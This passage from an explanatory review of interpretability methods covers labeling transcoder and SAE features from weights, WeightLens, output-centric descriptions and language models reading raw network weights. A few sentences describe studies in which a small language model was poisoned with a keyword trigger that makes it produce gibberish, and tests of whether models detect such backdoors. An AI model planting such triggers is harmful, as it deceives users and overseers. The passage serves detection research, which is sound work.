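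The team used two features to test how often that would work. For each one, they ranked the features of an earlier layer by virtual weight and again by average contribution over a dataset, then counted how many appeared near the top of both lists.

| | Shared among top 10 | Shared among top 20 | Shared among top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 to a layer 5 feature | 60% | 50% | 44% |
| Layer 2 to a layer 8 feature | 30% | 25% | 14% |

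Two random lists of ten from 24,576 features would almost never share even one, so the weights clearly carry information. But for the layer 8 feature, seven of the ten strongest connections were not among the ten that contributed most in practice, so someone who labeled it from the weights alone would have relied mostly on connections that matter less. Two features are too few to say how typical this is.

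The same thing can happen on a single prompt. For what appears to be the surname feature from the citation study, the Eastern European and English surname features ranked highest by weight, but three other layer 0 features contributed the most on one prompt that the team plotted.

The blind studies are also small and informal. Five of the nine guesses were correct, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 21% to 86% for the success rate. If the two mostly correct guesses count as successes, the interval is about 40% to 97%. The researchers decided when they had seen enough to guess, and they judged their own guesses. They also knew the tools well because they had built them. The paper describes the results as "a few qualitative case studies" and calls for more systematic analysis.

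For comparison, the team also read the top examples for 30 features in a layer 8 transcoder and found an interpretable pattern in 29 of them. Reading examples is an easier task, because a reader only has to find some pattern, while a blind guess has to match the pattern in the text. It takes a few minutes per feature, and tracing a graph by hand takes much longer. One layer of a small model has 24,576 features, which is too many to trace by hand, so the method is only practical at scale if a program can do the labeling.

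GPT-2 small is also tiny by current standards, and graphs in larger models may not be as easy to read. Researchers can now test this. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, the open-source library for tracing such graphs supports Gemma-2-2B, a small Llama model and Qwen3-4B.

### The greater-than behavior

The paper's other main test, described in the previous section, was not blind. It examined how GPT-2 small completes a date range with a later year. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already studied this behavior in 2023 and found neurons in the layer 10 MLP that lower the logits of years before the starting year and raise those of years after it. Dunefsky and colleagues could therefore compare their results with these earlier findings.

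Tracing one prompt led the researchers to the same MLP, in layer 10. According to the first version of the paper, two-digit numbers were almost always among the top five tokens that the weights connected to its important features. These connections and the logit effects are enough to label a feature as responding to starting years in a certain range and raising the logits of the years that come after them. Neither half of this label requires reading text that activates the feature. However, the weights didn't show which features to label. The researchers chose them by how much their activations varied across the 100 possible starting years.

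The researchers also tested whether these features function as their labels imply. They kept only the most variable features in layer 10, set the rest to zero, and measured how much more probability the model gave to correct years than to incorrect ones. They did the same with the MLP's neurons. A handful of features recovered most of the model's original performance, and when fewer than 24 units were kept, features did better than an equal number of neurons.

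Adding the 24th feature made performance drop sharply. This feature raises the logits of all years by roughly the same amount, which the researchers suggested might explain the drop. That explanation seems incomplete to me because an exactly equal boost would not change which years have the highest logits.

 Small differences between the years, or a side effect on normalization, could still account for it.

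*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, a later study by the interpretability company Goodfire, had more mixed results. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features on GPT-2 small and traced the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". They found several features that favor larger numbers, much like the earlier ones, but some worked only in a very narrow range. One affected the output only when the starting year was 11, which looks more like a memorized special case than a comparison. Another influential feature made small numbers more likely, the opposite of what the task requires.

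Part of the difference may come from how the two teams chose their features. One team chose the features that vary most across 100 starting years, which favors features that depend on the starting year, as a clean greater-than feature would. Goodfire chose features by their influence on a single prompt, and acknowledges that using many prompts might have filtered out some of the distracting features.

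For several of these features, the logit effects and the activating text also suggested different labels. The feature with the most influence on the answer "18" is active exactly where a larger year is about to appear. But its logit effects hardly depend on the starting year, and it can raise the logit of 62 even when the war began in 1790. Another feature raises the logits of even numbers after odd starting years, which suggests a label like "even number next", but in ordinary text it is most active on words like the "and" in "pros and cons". Goodfire's researchers proposed that it represents opposites in general, which would fit both observations, but they did not test this by changing the feature's activation.

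## How can labels be passed automatically from earlier features to later ones?

In the blind studies, researchers identified a layer 6 surname feature by finding the layer 0 features with the largest virtual weights to it and reading the tokens that activate them. WeightLens, which Golimblevskaia and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2026, automates this step. It labels first-layer features with lists of tokens, and features in later layers inherit tokens from the earlier features that feed them. The method needs no text dataset, and the basic version needs no second language model to write the labels.

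### The algorithm

WeightLens works through a model's transcoders from the first layer to the last. For each feature, it takes four steps:

1. It computes the feature's de-embedding and logit projection and keeps the outliers in both. Outliers in the de-embedding become candidates for what activates the feature. Outliers in the logit projection describe what the feature promotes.
2. It computes the virtual weights from all earlier features, keeps the outliers, and adds those features' token lists to the candidates.
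3. It runs the model on each candidate token by itself and discards every token that leaves the feature inactive.
4. It merges different forms of a word, such as "prepare" and "preparing", into one entry.

An outlier is a value with a high z-score, which is the number of standard deviations between the value and the average of its list. For tokens, the cutoff is 4 in GPT-2 small and 4.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. For upstream features, it is 3.

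Steps 1 to 3 can be written as a pair of formulas. Let $E_t$ be the embedding of token t, $T_i$ the final token list of upstream feature i, and $z_j(t)$ the activation of feature j when the model reads only token t. With Gemma's cutoffs, the candidates for feature j and its final list are

$$C_j = \{t : \mathrm{zscore}(E_t \cdot e_j) > 4.5\} \;\cup \bigcup_{i:\ \mathrm{zscore}(d_i \cdot e_j) > 3} T_i$$

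$$T_j = \{t \in C_j : z_j(t) > 0\}.$$

Every later feature can then use the list $T_j$, so a token can be passed from the first layer to the last. Unlike the tokens in $T_j$, the tokens a feature promotes are not tested. Golimblevskaia's team had no way to validate them and found that they can be noisy, so that part of the label is optional.

The cutoff of 3 for upstream features is loose. If virtual weights followed a normal distribution, about one in 740 would exceed it by chance. Gemma's transcoders have about 16,000 features per layer, so roughly 22 features from each earlier layer would pass, which adds up to more than 400 for a feature in layer 20. By the same calculation, only about one of Gemma's 256,000 tokens would pass the token cutoff of 4.5. Real weights need not follow a normal distribution, and many upstream features have no tokens to pass on. Still, most wrong candidates are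 probably inherited from upstream features, and the single-token test in step 3 has to remove them.

### The "all" feature

Feature 8684 in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B (L20F8684) is active on variants of the word "all", but its de-embedding doesn't show this. The top tokens are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", which look like the ends of Phnom Penh, de Gaulle and Kaiser Permanente. None of these tokens activates the feature when it appears in the input.

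Step 2 finds the right label for L20F8684. One of the strongest connections into it comes from L18F8684, whose de-embedding has "All", "all" and "ALL" among its top tokens. (Each layer numbers its features separately, so the shared number is a coincidence.) L20F8684 inherits these tokens, and they do activate it.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared these connections with an attribution graph that they computed with circuit-tracer for the prompt "The team completed all". The graph contains links that depend on the earlier words of the prompt, which the weights cannot show. For the two "all" features, the main contributions were:

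| Feature | Where its input came from | Contribution on the prompt | Does WeightLens find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L20F8684 | Embedding of "all" | +8.91 | No |
| L20F8684 | L18F8684 | +8.03 | Yes |
| L18F8684 | Embedding of "all" | +60.67 | Yes |
| L18F8684 | L0F1735 | +8.39 | Yes |

The earlier feature gets its input almost entirely from the word. The later feature gets nearly as much input from the earlier feature as from the word. A third connection, from L16F4888 to L20F8684, also appears in both the weights and the prompt's graph.

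The embedding of "all" is the largest contributor to L20F8684, even though the de-embedding ranks "Penh" higher. This is probably because the graph also counts contributions that pass through attention heads, which the de-embedding leaves out, and there are many heads between the first layer and layer 20. The de-embedding is also a ranking, so "all" could have a fairly high score and still fall below a few rare tokens.

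How often a de-embedding fails like this depends on the layer and the model. Liu and Deng tested whether the top ten tokens of SAE features form a coherent group, with similar spellings, similar embeddings, and scores concentrated on a few tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, many features passed this test on the input side in the first layers, but almost none did after the first third of the model. A method that used only de-embeddings would probably label few features in the remaining layers.

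In Gemma-2, the pass rate fell in the middle layers and rose again toward the end. Liu and Deng expected this because Gemma uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, and its SAE features have similar encoder and decoder vectors. A readable de-embedding in a late Gemma layer may therefore show what a feature predicts rather than what activates it. Transcoder features may differ from SAE features, but this ambiguity is another reason to test candidate tokens by running the model.

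### Two assumptions and where they fail

WeightLens rests on two assumptions. The first is that a connection in the weights reflects meaningful structure only if it is much stronger than the other connections. The second is that a token that has strong support in the weights and really belongs to a feature should activate that feature in any context, or with no context.

The "all" example supports the first assumption, since the strongest connections in the weights were also active on a real prompt. But it covers only one pair of features on a four-word prompt, and the researchers acknowledge that the same connections may not appear every time the model reads "all". The example also doesn't test the "only if" part of the assumption, which implies that weaker connections don't matter. In the earlier GPT-2 counts, many of the features that contributed most in practice did not have the largest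 weights, which suggests that weaker connections do matter.

Being an outlier is no guarantee of meaning either. L21F199 in Gemma is active on mentions of insects that live on plants, especially larvae. Its strongest connections include a feature for questions and FAQ pages, which has no obvious link to caterpillars. Several other strong connections come from features whose tokens are partly related and partly not. The single-token test removes the unrelated tokens, so the final label is better than the connections it came from. (Why unrelated features have such large weights is a separate question, and the answer involves interference.)

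The second assumption makes sense for the connections WeightLens uses. A virtual weight without attention links two features at the same token position, so a chain of such weights can start from a single token. If a feature also depends on earlier tokens in the sentence, one token may not be enough.

This seems to happen with L3F9607, which fires on code that draws plots with matplotlib, a Python graphics library. One of its strong upstream connections is to L2F13784, a feature for words like "plots" and "plotted". The connection looks sensible, but L3F9607 stays inactive when the model reads those words alone, so WeightLens discards them. Perhaps the feature needs other signs of code before it fires. The researchers could not tell from the weights whether the connection was meaningful.

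The label that remains is "receptor", which is correct but incomplete. The word activates the feature by itself and appears often in the text on which the feature is most active, but a reader wouldn't guess from the label that the feature is also related to plotting. The description on Neuronpedia, "snippets of python code using matplotlib", covers plotting but doesn't mention receptors.

The test is also narrower than the assumption, because it covers only tokens without context, while the assumption covers tokens in any context. A token can pass and still fail to activate the feature in many real sentences.

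The citation feature from the blind studies would be hard for WeightLens to explain because WeightLens would test the bracket, surname, year and semicolon one at a time. A year such as 1973 would presumably fail because the feature fires on semicolons, and even the semicolon might fail without the rest of the citation. A list of tokens can show that a feature fires on any of several tokens, but not that it fires on one only when it follows the others.

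### How a wrong label would spread

Suppose WeightLens skipped the single-token test. L21F199 would keep the tokens from the FAQ feature alongside the ones about insects. If a layer 23 feature about garden pests had a strong, sensible connection to L21F199, it would inherit "FAQ" from it. We couldn't detect this mistake from the layer 23 weights, because the error was already in L21F199's label.

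The errors also accumulate. If each link replaced a fifth of the correct tokens with wrong ones, only about a third of the tokens would be correct after five links (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The lists would get longer too. A feature that inherits five tokens from each of ten upstream features has up to 50, and a feature that inherits all the tokens of ten such features has up to 500. These numbers are only illustrative. Golimblevskaia's team argues that errors would compound and quickly ruin the labels of later features, but reports no measurements with the test switched off.

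The test should stop most errors early, because a wrong token has to activate each new feature to spread further. Missing tokens can still affect later features. L3F9607 can pass on "receptor" but not "plot", so a later feature that relies on it for plotting code gets the less useful half of its meaning. That later feature could still inherit "plot" directly from L2F13784, because step 2 looks at all earlier layers, not just the previous one. But about two thirds of the features in Gemma have no surviving tokens, so they have nothing to pass on.

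### Passing on tokens or written labels

The obvious way to avoid the limits of token lists is to pass on descriptions instead. An explainer model could receive the labels of the features upstream and downstream of a target feature, along with the strength of each connection, and infer what the target does. Given "surname", "year", "semicolon" and "academic publishers", a good language model would surely suggest citations, even if no single item on that list activates the feature alone.

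WeightLens does not pass labels from earlier features to later ones, even in the version that uses an explainer model. For each feature, that version gives GPT-4o mini lists of the tokens that activate it, the tokens it promotes and the tokens it suppresses. In the prompt's example, a feature that is activated by "on" and promotes "behalf" is labeled as the token "on" in the phrase "on behalf of". The prompts for the companion method, CircuitLens, contain fragments of text and sometimes a list of important tokens, but no descriptions of neighboring features.

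The researchers used neighbors' meanings when they interpreted features themselves. One group of inputs to L21F612 came from medical text, and the upstream features that contributed to it included ones for arms and other body parts, joint and bone diseases, and medical procedures on animals. L21F612 turned out to promote names of body parts. So a feature's neighbors can provide information about its meaning, at least to someone who already has good labels for them.

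Two systems from 2026 come close to passing labels automatically from earlier features to later ones. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) presents the closer one. GPT-5 mini first describes every feature in a prompt's attribution graph, using five text samples and the tokens the feature promotes and suppresses. It then reads these descriptions, starting with those of the 50 most influential features, and sorts the features into named groups. On prompts such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", it found a group for the unstated middle step (here, Texas) in 97 of 100 cases.

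Here a language model reads the written labels of many features at once and combines them sensibly, but it isn't given the connections between those features. Patel and colleagues list this among the limitations and note that people interpreting a feature also look at the features around it. The model names a group of features and leaves the descriptions of individual features unchanged. On arithmetic prompts, the group labels were too coarse to capture the structure that earlier work had found.

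*ADAG*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), labels groups of neurons by their connections to the prompt and the output rather than to neighboring features. It measures how much each token in the prompt contributed to a group and how much the group contributed to each likely next token. One explainer model describes the input contributions and another describes the output contributions. Intermediate features affect these contributions, but the explainers aren't given their labels. For eight groups in the state capitals task, the descriptions predicted the input contributions about as well as human-written labels did, with an average correlation of 0.77 against 0.78. They predicted the output contributions better than the human-written labels did, with 0.81 against 0.65.

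Other recent systems rely even less on neighboring features. *From Input to Output* (2026) uses an agent to connect the text that activates an SAE feature with the feature's effect on the model's output. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) turns a feature's decoder vector into a written explanation without examining activating text for each feature.

As of early December 2026, no published system appears to label a feature by giving an explainer model the written labels of its upstream and downstream neighbors and the connection strengths. This is a bit surprising, since all the parts exist. One reason for caution may be that written labels are harder to check than tokens. WeightLens can test the token "plots" with a single run of the model, but testing the label "plotting code" requires someone to produce plotting code. An undetected error would then spread to later features, as described above.

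### Language models that read raw weights

A more direct approach is to give a language model the weights and ask what they do. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, November 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra can work out from a printout of a small network's weights what the network has learned to do. Given 17,253 numbers and no tools, it identified a network that plays the video game Breakout and stated 99% confidence.

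Other researchers tested the claim within weeks. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, found that both Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 named the right game in 12 of 12 attempts. When the researchers shuffled the weights, both models did no better than chance, so the answers came from the weights.

They came mostly from the first layer, though. Each input to these networks represents one kind of object in one cell of a 10-by-10 grid, and the prompt describes each kind. The first-layer weights can therefore be read almost as a picture of the grid. Like the numbers in a feature's de-embedding, they are readable because one end of each connection already has a meaning.

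On three games for which the researchers trained their own networks, Astra recovered the layout but missed most of the rules. For a version of Whac-A-Mole, it found all nine holes and named the game in all three runs, but it described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them, when the player has to stand still to hit them. It did better in one run on a shooting game, where it inferred that "up" and "down" fire shots because both actions had strong weights even though the player never leaves the middle row.

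The same team got much better results with networks that language models had written. Astra and Opus 5.5 each translated one of Astra's Breakout networks into Python code that chose the same move in all 49,189 game states tested. But only 815 of that network's 20,486 weights are nonzero, and its units act as on/off switches. Transcoder features come from trained networks, which don't have this structure.

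In language models, the results were shallower. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra the weights of two small models, one of which they had poisoned by training it to produce gibberish whenever it reads a certain keyword. Astra picked the poisoned model in all 10 runs when the poison had been present throughout training, but never found the keyword. It detected changes in the embeddings of some very rare tokens, at the readable end of the network, and mistook those tokens for the trigger. The changes were more likely traces of the gibberish.

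*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) tested what a model can work out about a network without seeing its embedding and unembedding, the ends that are readable. Claude Opus 5.5 received only the middle layers of three small language models trained on Python code, Japanese in Roman letters, and English, and could analyze them with code. In all 15 runs, it found the attention head that copies earlier text, but answered "English" when asked about the training data. It had worked out a mechanism but not what the mechanism operates on, which is the same trouble researchers have with unlabeled features in middle layers. The failure isn't universal, since Astra had named the right language in all six attempts in the original study, although the two studies used different models and networks.

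Multiplying through several layers is also a weak point. *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) trained a language model to read the weights of tiny transformers with about 2,000 parameters. When the language model had to simulate a whole MLP block in one pass, its accuracy stalled at 45%, which it could reach while ignoring the MLP's weights. A full simulation of the transformer reached 99% accuracy when the language model did only the individual multiplications and ordinary code handled the steps in between.

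Kabra and colleagues then trained a version to answer short diagnostic questions about weights, and it was fairly good at detecting hidden backdoors. None of these studies had a model label the features of an SAE or transcoder, so they provide little evidence of how well that would work. They suggest it would help to compute the virtual weights first and attach readable labels to both ends, as a system based on neighbors' labels would.

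Such a system would have to guard against plausible guesses. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers. One was trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes, four of vehicles and six of animals. Claude found the two groups in the weights of the last layer and named the classes. When Ahmed changed the order of the outputs, Claude still found the vehicle group from the weights, but it named the classes from its memory of the standard order, so it labeled the airplane output "bird".

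An explainer that is given neighbors' labels could make the same mistake. Given "surname" and "year", it might answer "citation" from the labels alone, even if the connection strengths pointed to something else, such as a list of birth dates. Researchers could easily adapt Ahmed's test to check for this by swapping the connection strengths among the neighbors, keeping the labels fixed, and seeing whether the explainer's answer changes.

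## What do a feature's downstream effects add to its description?

Knowing what activates a feature isn't enough to know what the feature does. Feature 5635 in layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B is most active on words like "Inauguration", "Election", "Race" and "funeral", so a label based on those words would be something like "events". But the tokens it promotes most are "week", "weekend", "day", "month" and "year". The blog post *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, which gives this example, concludes that the feature activates on events and promotes words for when they happen, as in "election year" or "inauguration day".

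What activates a feature can differ from what the feature does downstream, because it reads with one vector and writes with another. Training an SAE to reproduce its input pushes the two vectors toward each other, but they don't have to match. Liu and Deng measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. It averaged about 0.8 in SAEs for Gemma-2-9B, dropping to about 0.55 in early layers, and was much lower in SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B. Training pushes a transcoder's vectors together even less, because a transcoder has to reproduce an MLP's output, which differs from the MLP's input.

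Researchers have tried to use features' downstream effects to describe them since the first automated labels. In 2023, OpenAI tried to explain raw GPT-2 neurons by the next tokens their weights promote. According to Liu and Deng, these explanations generally did worse than the baseline, as we would expect from polysemantic neurons. Sparse features made the idea more practical. In 2024, the research group EleutherAI began showing its explainer model the tokens that a feature promotes, and in May 2025 Neuronpedia added a labeling method that does the same.

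### Two ways to read the output side

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compared two methods to test how much a feature's effects on the model's output add to its description.

VocabProj applies the model's final normalization to a feature's decoder vector, then projects the result to logits. GPT-4o mini writes a description from the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest.

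TokenChange runs the model on 32 random snippets of 32 tokens each, first normally and then with the feature's activation fixed at a high value. It ranks tokens by the average change in their logits over all positions and snippets, and GPT-4o mini describes the feature from the top 20 and bottom 20 tokens.

VocabProj covers only the direct path from the feature to the logits, whereas TokenChange also includes the feature's effects through later layers. However, TokenChange measures these effects in an artificial situation, with the feature active at every token of unrelated text, perhaps at a strength it rarely reaches in practice.

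The researchers compared both methods with the standard pipeline, which uses the five passages that activate each feature most. They also combined all three, either by giving the explainer all the raw evidence at once or by joining the three finished descriptions. They tested about 12,000 units, made up of SAE features from Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-2 small, and MLP neurons from Llama-3.1-8B Instruct.

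### Testing each side separately

The input test measures how well a description predicts what activates a feature. Gemini 1.5 Pro uses the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passes if the average peak activation is higher on the first five.

The output test measures how well the description predicts the feature's effect on generated text. The model continues three short openings, such as "I think", while the researchers hold the feature at four strengths, two positive and two negative. They do the same with two random features. GPT-4o mini then picks which of the three sets of texts fits the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

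The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed each test, with the input test first. The 95% margins of error are between 1 and 3 points.

| | Gemma-2-2B, residual stream SAEs | Gemma-2-2B, MLP SAEs | Llama-3.1-8B, residual stream SAEs | Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating text | 57 / 49 | 50 / 35 | 30 / 72 | 86 / 37 |
| VocabProj | 50 / 57 | 21 / 37 | 18 / 64 | 71 / 46 |
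| TokenChange | 45 / 55 | 22 / 40 | 21 / 72 | 74 / 44 |
| All three, raw evidence | 67 / 65 | 56 / 49 | 36 / 71 | 86 / 42 |
| All three, joined descriptions | 58 / 67 | 32 / 50 | 29 / 75 | 85 / 45 |

Activating text did best of the three single methods on every input test. Results on the output test were more mixed, although Gur-Arieh and colleagues write that the output methods did best there just as consistently. VocabProj was ahead of activating text for Gemma and for the Llama neurons, but 8 points behind it for the Llama residual stream features and slightly behind for Llama's MLP SAEs and GPT-2's residual stream SAEs. Activating text did very well for Llama's features, even though one would expect it to be a poor guide to them because their encoder and decoder vectors are less alike than Gemma's.

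The combinations are the more convincing result. For Gemma's residual stream features, adding the output evidence raised the input score from 57 to 67, so knowing what a feature promotes also helps predict what activates it. Some of the gain may come from the descriptions being longer. The researchers suggest that this gives the model writing the test sentences more chances to include an activating word.

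Scores on the input test aren't comparable across columns. A useless description of a neuron would pass about half the time, because a neuron nearly always has some activation and one of the two averages has to be higher. A sparse feature is often zero on all ten sentences, which gives a tie and counts as a failure. This is probably why SAE features can score below 20% while the neurons score above 70%, even though neurons are harder to interpret.

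Because both tests rely on language models, six graduate students also rated descriptions of 100 Gemma features. Their ratings put the methods in the same order. Activating text beat VocabProj on the input side and lost to it on the output side, though by less than expected, and the combination was best on both.

The researchers then compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 Gemma features, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. In 41 pairs, the descriptions meant much the same thing. In 23, they covered different aspects that fit together, as with events and units of time. In another 23, VocabProj gave a more general version of the same idea, and the last 13 pairs had no clear relation. So for over a third of these features, a correct description of one side (inputs or effects) would have left out or misrepresented the other.

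VocabProj also takes little computation. For every MLP feature in Gemma-2-2B, it takes about 140 times less than collecting activating text from a modest sample of 25,000 passages, and TokenChange takes about 390 times less.

### Features without any activating text

Some SAE features never activate on the text that researchers run through the model. The standard pipeline can't label these "dead" features, which make up as much as 29% of some Gemma-2 SAEs. But a logit projection can be computed for every feature, including dead ones.

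Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the output methods to look for text that would activate 1,850 dead features in Gemma-2-2B. For each feature, Gemini wrote 150 sentences based on the output descriptions, and the team built another 1,450 prompts from the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses. For 62% of the features in the residual stream SAEs and 9% of those in the MLP SAEs, at least one prompt activated the feature. That fits the input test, where VocabProj also did much worse on Gemma's MLP features.

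In one case, VocabProj described a dead feature in layer 23 as "gaming, focusing on players, gameplay, and game mechanics". The feature fired on a line about player agency and branching narratives, and amplifying it made the model write about game tutorials and unbalanced games.

That feature was unusual, because Gemini's sentences activated only 12% of the revived features. Nearly three quarters responded to a single token placed after the start-of-text marker. The paper doesn't report how many features would have responded to 1,600 prompts of random tokens, so it's hard to tell how much the logit projection contributed.

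### How many features have readable tokens?

VocabProj produces a description for any feature, even one whose top tokens have nothing in common. Liu and Deng wanted to know how often the tokens do form a coherent group. They used four projections, which require only the weights of the model and its SAEs:

| Feature vector | Multiplied by | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Token embeddings | Which input tokens drive the feature |
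| Decoder | Unembedding matrix | Which output tokens it promotes |
| Decoder | Next layer's query weights | How it changes what its position attends to |
| Decoder | Next layer's key weights | How it changes the attention its position receives |

The researchers call a feature "semantic" if its tokens meet the same three criteria as before: similar spellings, similar embeddings, and scores concentrated on a few tokens. To compare spellings, they take each pair of the top ten tokens, count the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other, divide by the length of the longer token, and subtract the result from 1. For example, turning "trust" into "distrust" takes three insertions, so their similarity is 1 − 3/8, or 0.625. They compare embeddings for the same ten tokens and measure concentration by the entropy of the top 100 scores, which must be low.

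One feature that passes is number 2250 in layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B, whose top tokens include "trusted", "Trust", "distrust" and "mistrust". The topic is obvious from these tokens, but they don't show whether the feature is about trust or the lack of it.

On the output side, an average of 24.0% of features in Gemma-2-2B and 25.6% in Gemma-2-9B met all three criteria. These percentages depend heavily on the cutoffs. Liu and Deng set each cutoff at the median for a layer two thirds of the way through the model, so half of that layer's features pass any single criterion. With cutoffs at the 25th percentile, about 50% of Gemma's features would pass, and at the 75th percentile, about 10% would.

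The pattern across layers hardly depends on the cutoffs. In Gemma, the output-side and input-side pass rates are both U-shaped across the layers. In Llama, which has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, the output-side rate climbs from near zero to over 50% in the last layer, while the input-side rate peaks early and then declines.

Before their main experiments, Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried several versions of VocabProj and dropped the ones that used encoder vectors or token embeddings because they scored worse on average across all layers. But in Llama's first layers, the output tokens are almost never coherent, while the input tokens often are, so a labeling system would do better to use the encoder there and the decoder in later layers.

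Llama-3-70B-Instruct provided a check on the three criteria by classifying whether a feature's top five tokens had one coherent meaning. Its answers agreed with the criteria about 91% of the time, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.83. (Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.) However, the sample left out features that passed only one or two of the criteria, which are presumably the hard cases. The model was also given only the tokens, so its answers could confirm that a list was coherent but not that it described the feature.

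### Does removing the feature change those tokens?

Liu and Deng tested whether the projection predicts a real effect by switching off up to 100 semantic features from each of eight layers in Gemma-2-9B and eight in Llama-3.1-8B. For each feature, they ran the model on the text that activates it most, set the feature to zero at its peak, and measured how much the logit of the feature's top token changed. For comparison, they removed a feature that failed all three criteria, had a decoder vector of nearly the same length, and was active on the same token.

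Removing the semantic feature changed the logit more than removing the other feature in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for semantic features and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the other features. In Gemma, the effect was by far the largest in the last layer tested, where the model has few steps left before the logits.

The comparison favors semantic features. The researchers measured the semantic feature's own top token, which the other feature had no particular reason to affect. They also tested the semantic feature at its peak activation, while the other feature only had to be active. A feature's output is its decoder vector times its activation, so two features with equally long vectors can have outputs of very different sizes. Semantic features also changed the model's whole prediction much more than the others did, but the difference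 in activation could explain part of that too. Still, the projections do identify tokens that these features affect. The median change of 0.8 or more is substantial even without the comparison, since adding 0.8 to a logit multiplies a token's odds by about 2.2.

### Features that direct attention

About three quarters of Gemma's features failed the output-side criteria. Some may be noise, but others may affect the model's internal computation, and attention is an obvious place to look for those effects.

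An attention head compares a query vector from the current position with key vectors from that position and earlier ones. A feature active at a position contributes to both. Liu and Deng calculated these contributions for each head h in the next layer, with normalization applied to each decoder vector separately:

$$q_i^{(h)} = \mathrm{norm}(d_i)\,W_Q^{(h)}, \qquad k_j^{(h)} = \mathrm{norm}(d_j)\,W_K^{(h)}, \qquad s_{ij}^{(h)} = \frac{q_i^{(h)} \cdot k_j^{(h)}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} .$$

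If $s_{ij}$ is high, a position where feature i is active tends to attend to positions where feature j is active. The researchers then simulated a competition in which each feature, acting as a query, divides its attention among all the features in the dictionary.

They looked for two kinds of specialists. A query specialist gives more than 95% of its attention to just ten features in at least one head. A key hub receives an average of more than 25% of the attention of its ten strongest queries in at least one head. Averaged over all layers, this is how common they were:

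| | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query specialists | 39.5% | 53.8% | 9.8% |
| Key hubs | 2.9% | 6.2% | 0.9% |

Like the pass rates for tokens, these shares depend on the cutoffs. A feature also needs to qualify in only one head, and most specialists qualify in just a few. Llama's numbers may be lower partly because its dictionary has 32,768 features, compared with 16,384 for Gemma-2-9B. Each feature therefore has more competitors, and a larger dictionary may also split one concept over several features with weaker scores. The simulation is also unrealistic, because perhaps a few hundred features are active on a real token.

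The variation across layers suggests that the measure picks up something real. Gemma-2 alternates between layers that attend only to nearby text and layers that attend to all of it, and the number of specialists rises and falls in the same two-layer cycle. Llama's layers don't alternate this way, and its number of specialists doesn't follow this cycle.

Liu and Deng tested the specialists by removing them, again with a matched feature for comparison. In 93% to 100% of pairs, removing a query specialist had a larger effect on where its position attended than removing the matched feature did, and the typical effect was at least 43 times as large. Removing a key hub had the larger effect in 88% to 98% of pairs, and the typical effect was 9 to 37 times as large.

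The key hubs' effects were small in absolute terms. Removing one typically changed the average attention from later tokens by about 0.1 percentage points, though averaging over 50 to 80 tokens could hide a strong effect on two or three of them. The comparison also measured only the size of the change, not its direction, so it doesn't confirm that hubs attract attention. As before, the specialists were at their peak activation, while the matched features may not have been.

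Attention scores were highest in the middle layers, where the fewest Gemma features have readable tokens. Within a layer, Gemma's semantic features tended to have lower attention scores than the rest, although the two groups overlapped a lot. Llama's later layers were similar, but in its early layers, features with readable input tokens could have the higher scores. So a feature with an unreadable list of tokens may still be meaningful, because it may determine where the model attends.

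### What a logit projection misses

Like any direct connection, a logit projection leaves out what a feature does through later features and attention heads. Suppose feature A's logit projection gives the token "Texas" a score of zero, but A excites feature B with a virtual weight of 0.75, and B raises the logit of "Texas" by 0.4 for each unit of activation. If B is already active, an activation of 4 in A adds 3 to B's activation and therefore 1.2 to the logit of "Texas" (ignoring normalization).

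The scores of VocabProj and TokenChange suggest how much the indirect effects matter, because only TokenChange includes them. On the output test, TokenChange scored 8 points higher for Llama's residual stream SAEs, 5 points higher for its MLP SAEs and 3 points higher for Gemma's MLP SAEs. For the other four groups, the two methods were within 2 points of each other. Indirect effects seem to improve some descriptions and make little difference to others, but the comparison is rough because the methods also gave the explainer different numbers of tokens.

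A newer method estimates indirect effects without amplifying each feature. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, measures how a small change in the residual stream at one layer affects the final residual stream, including the effects that pass through attention to later positions. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that averaging these slopes over generic text gives one matrix $J_\ell$ for each layer. For a feature with decoder vector $d_i$, the token scores would be

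$$(J_\ell\, d_i)^{\top} W_U .$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity, this is the ordinary logit projection. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses essentially this method to rank tokens for a residual-stream direction, and the same calculation would work for a feature's decoder vector.

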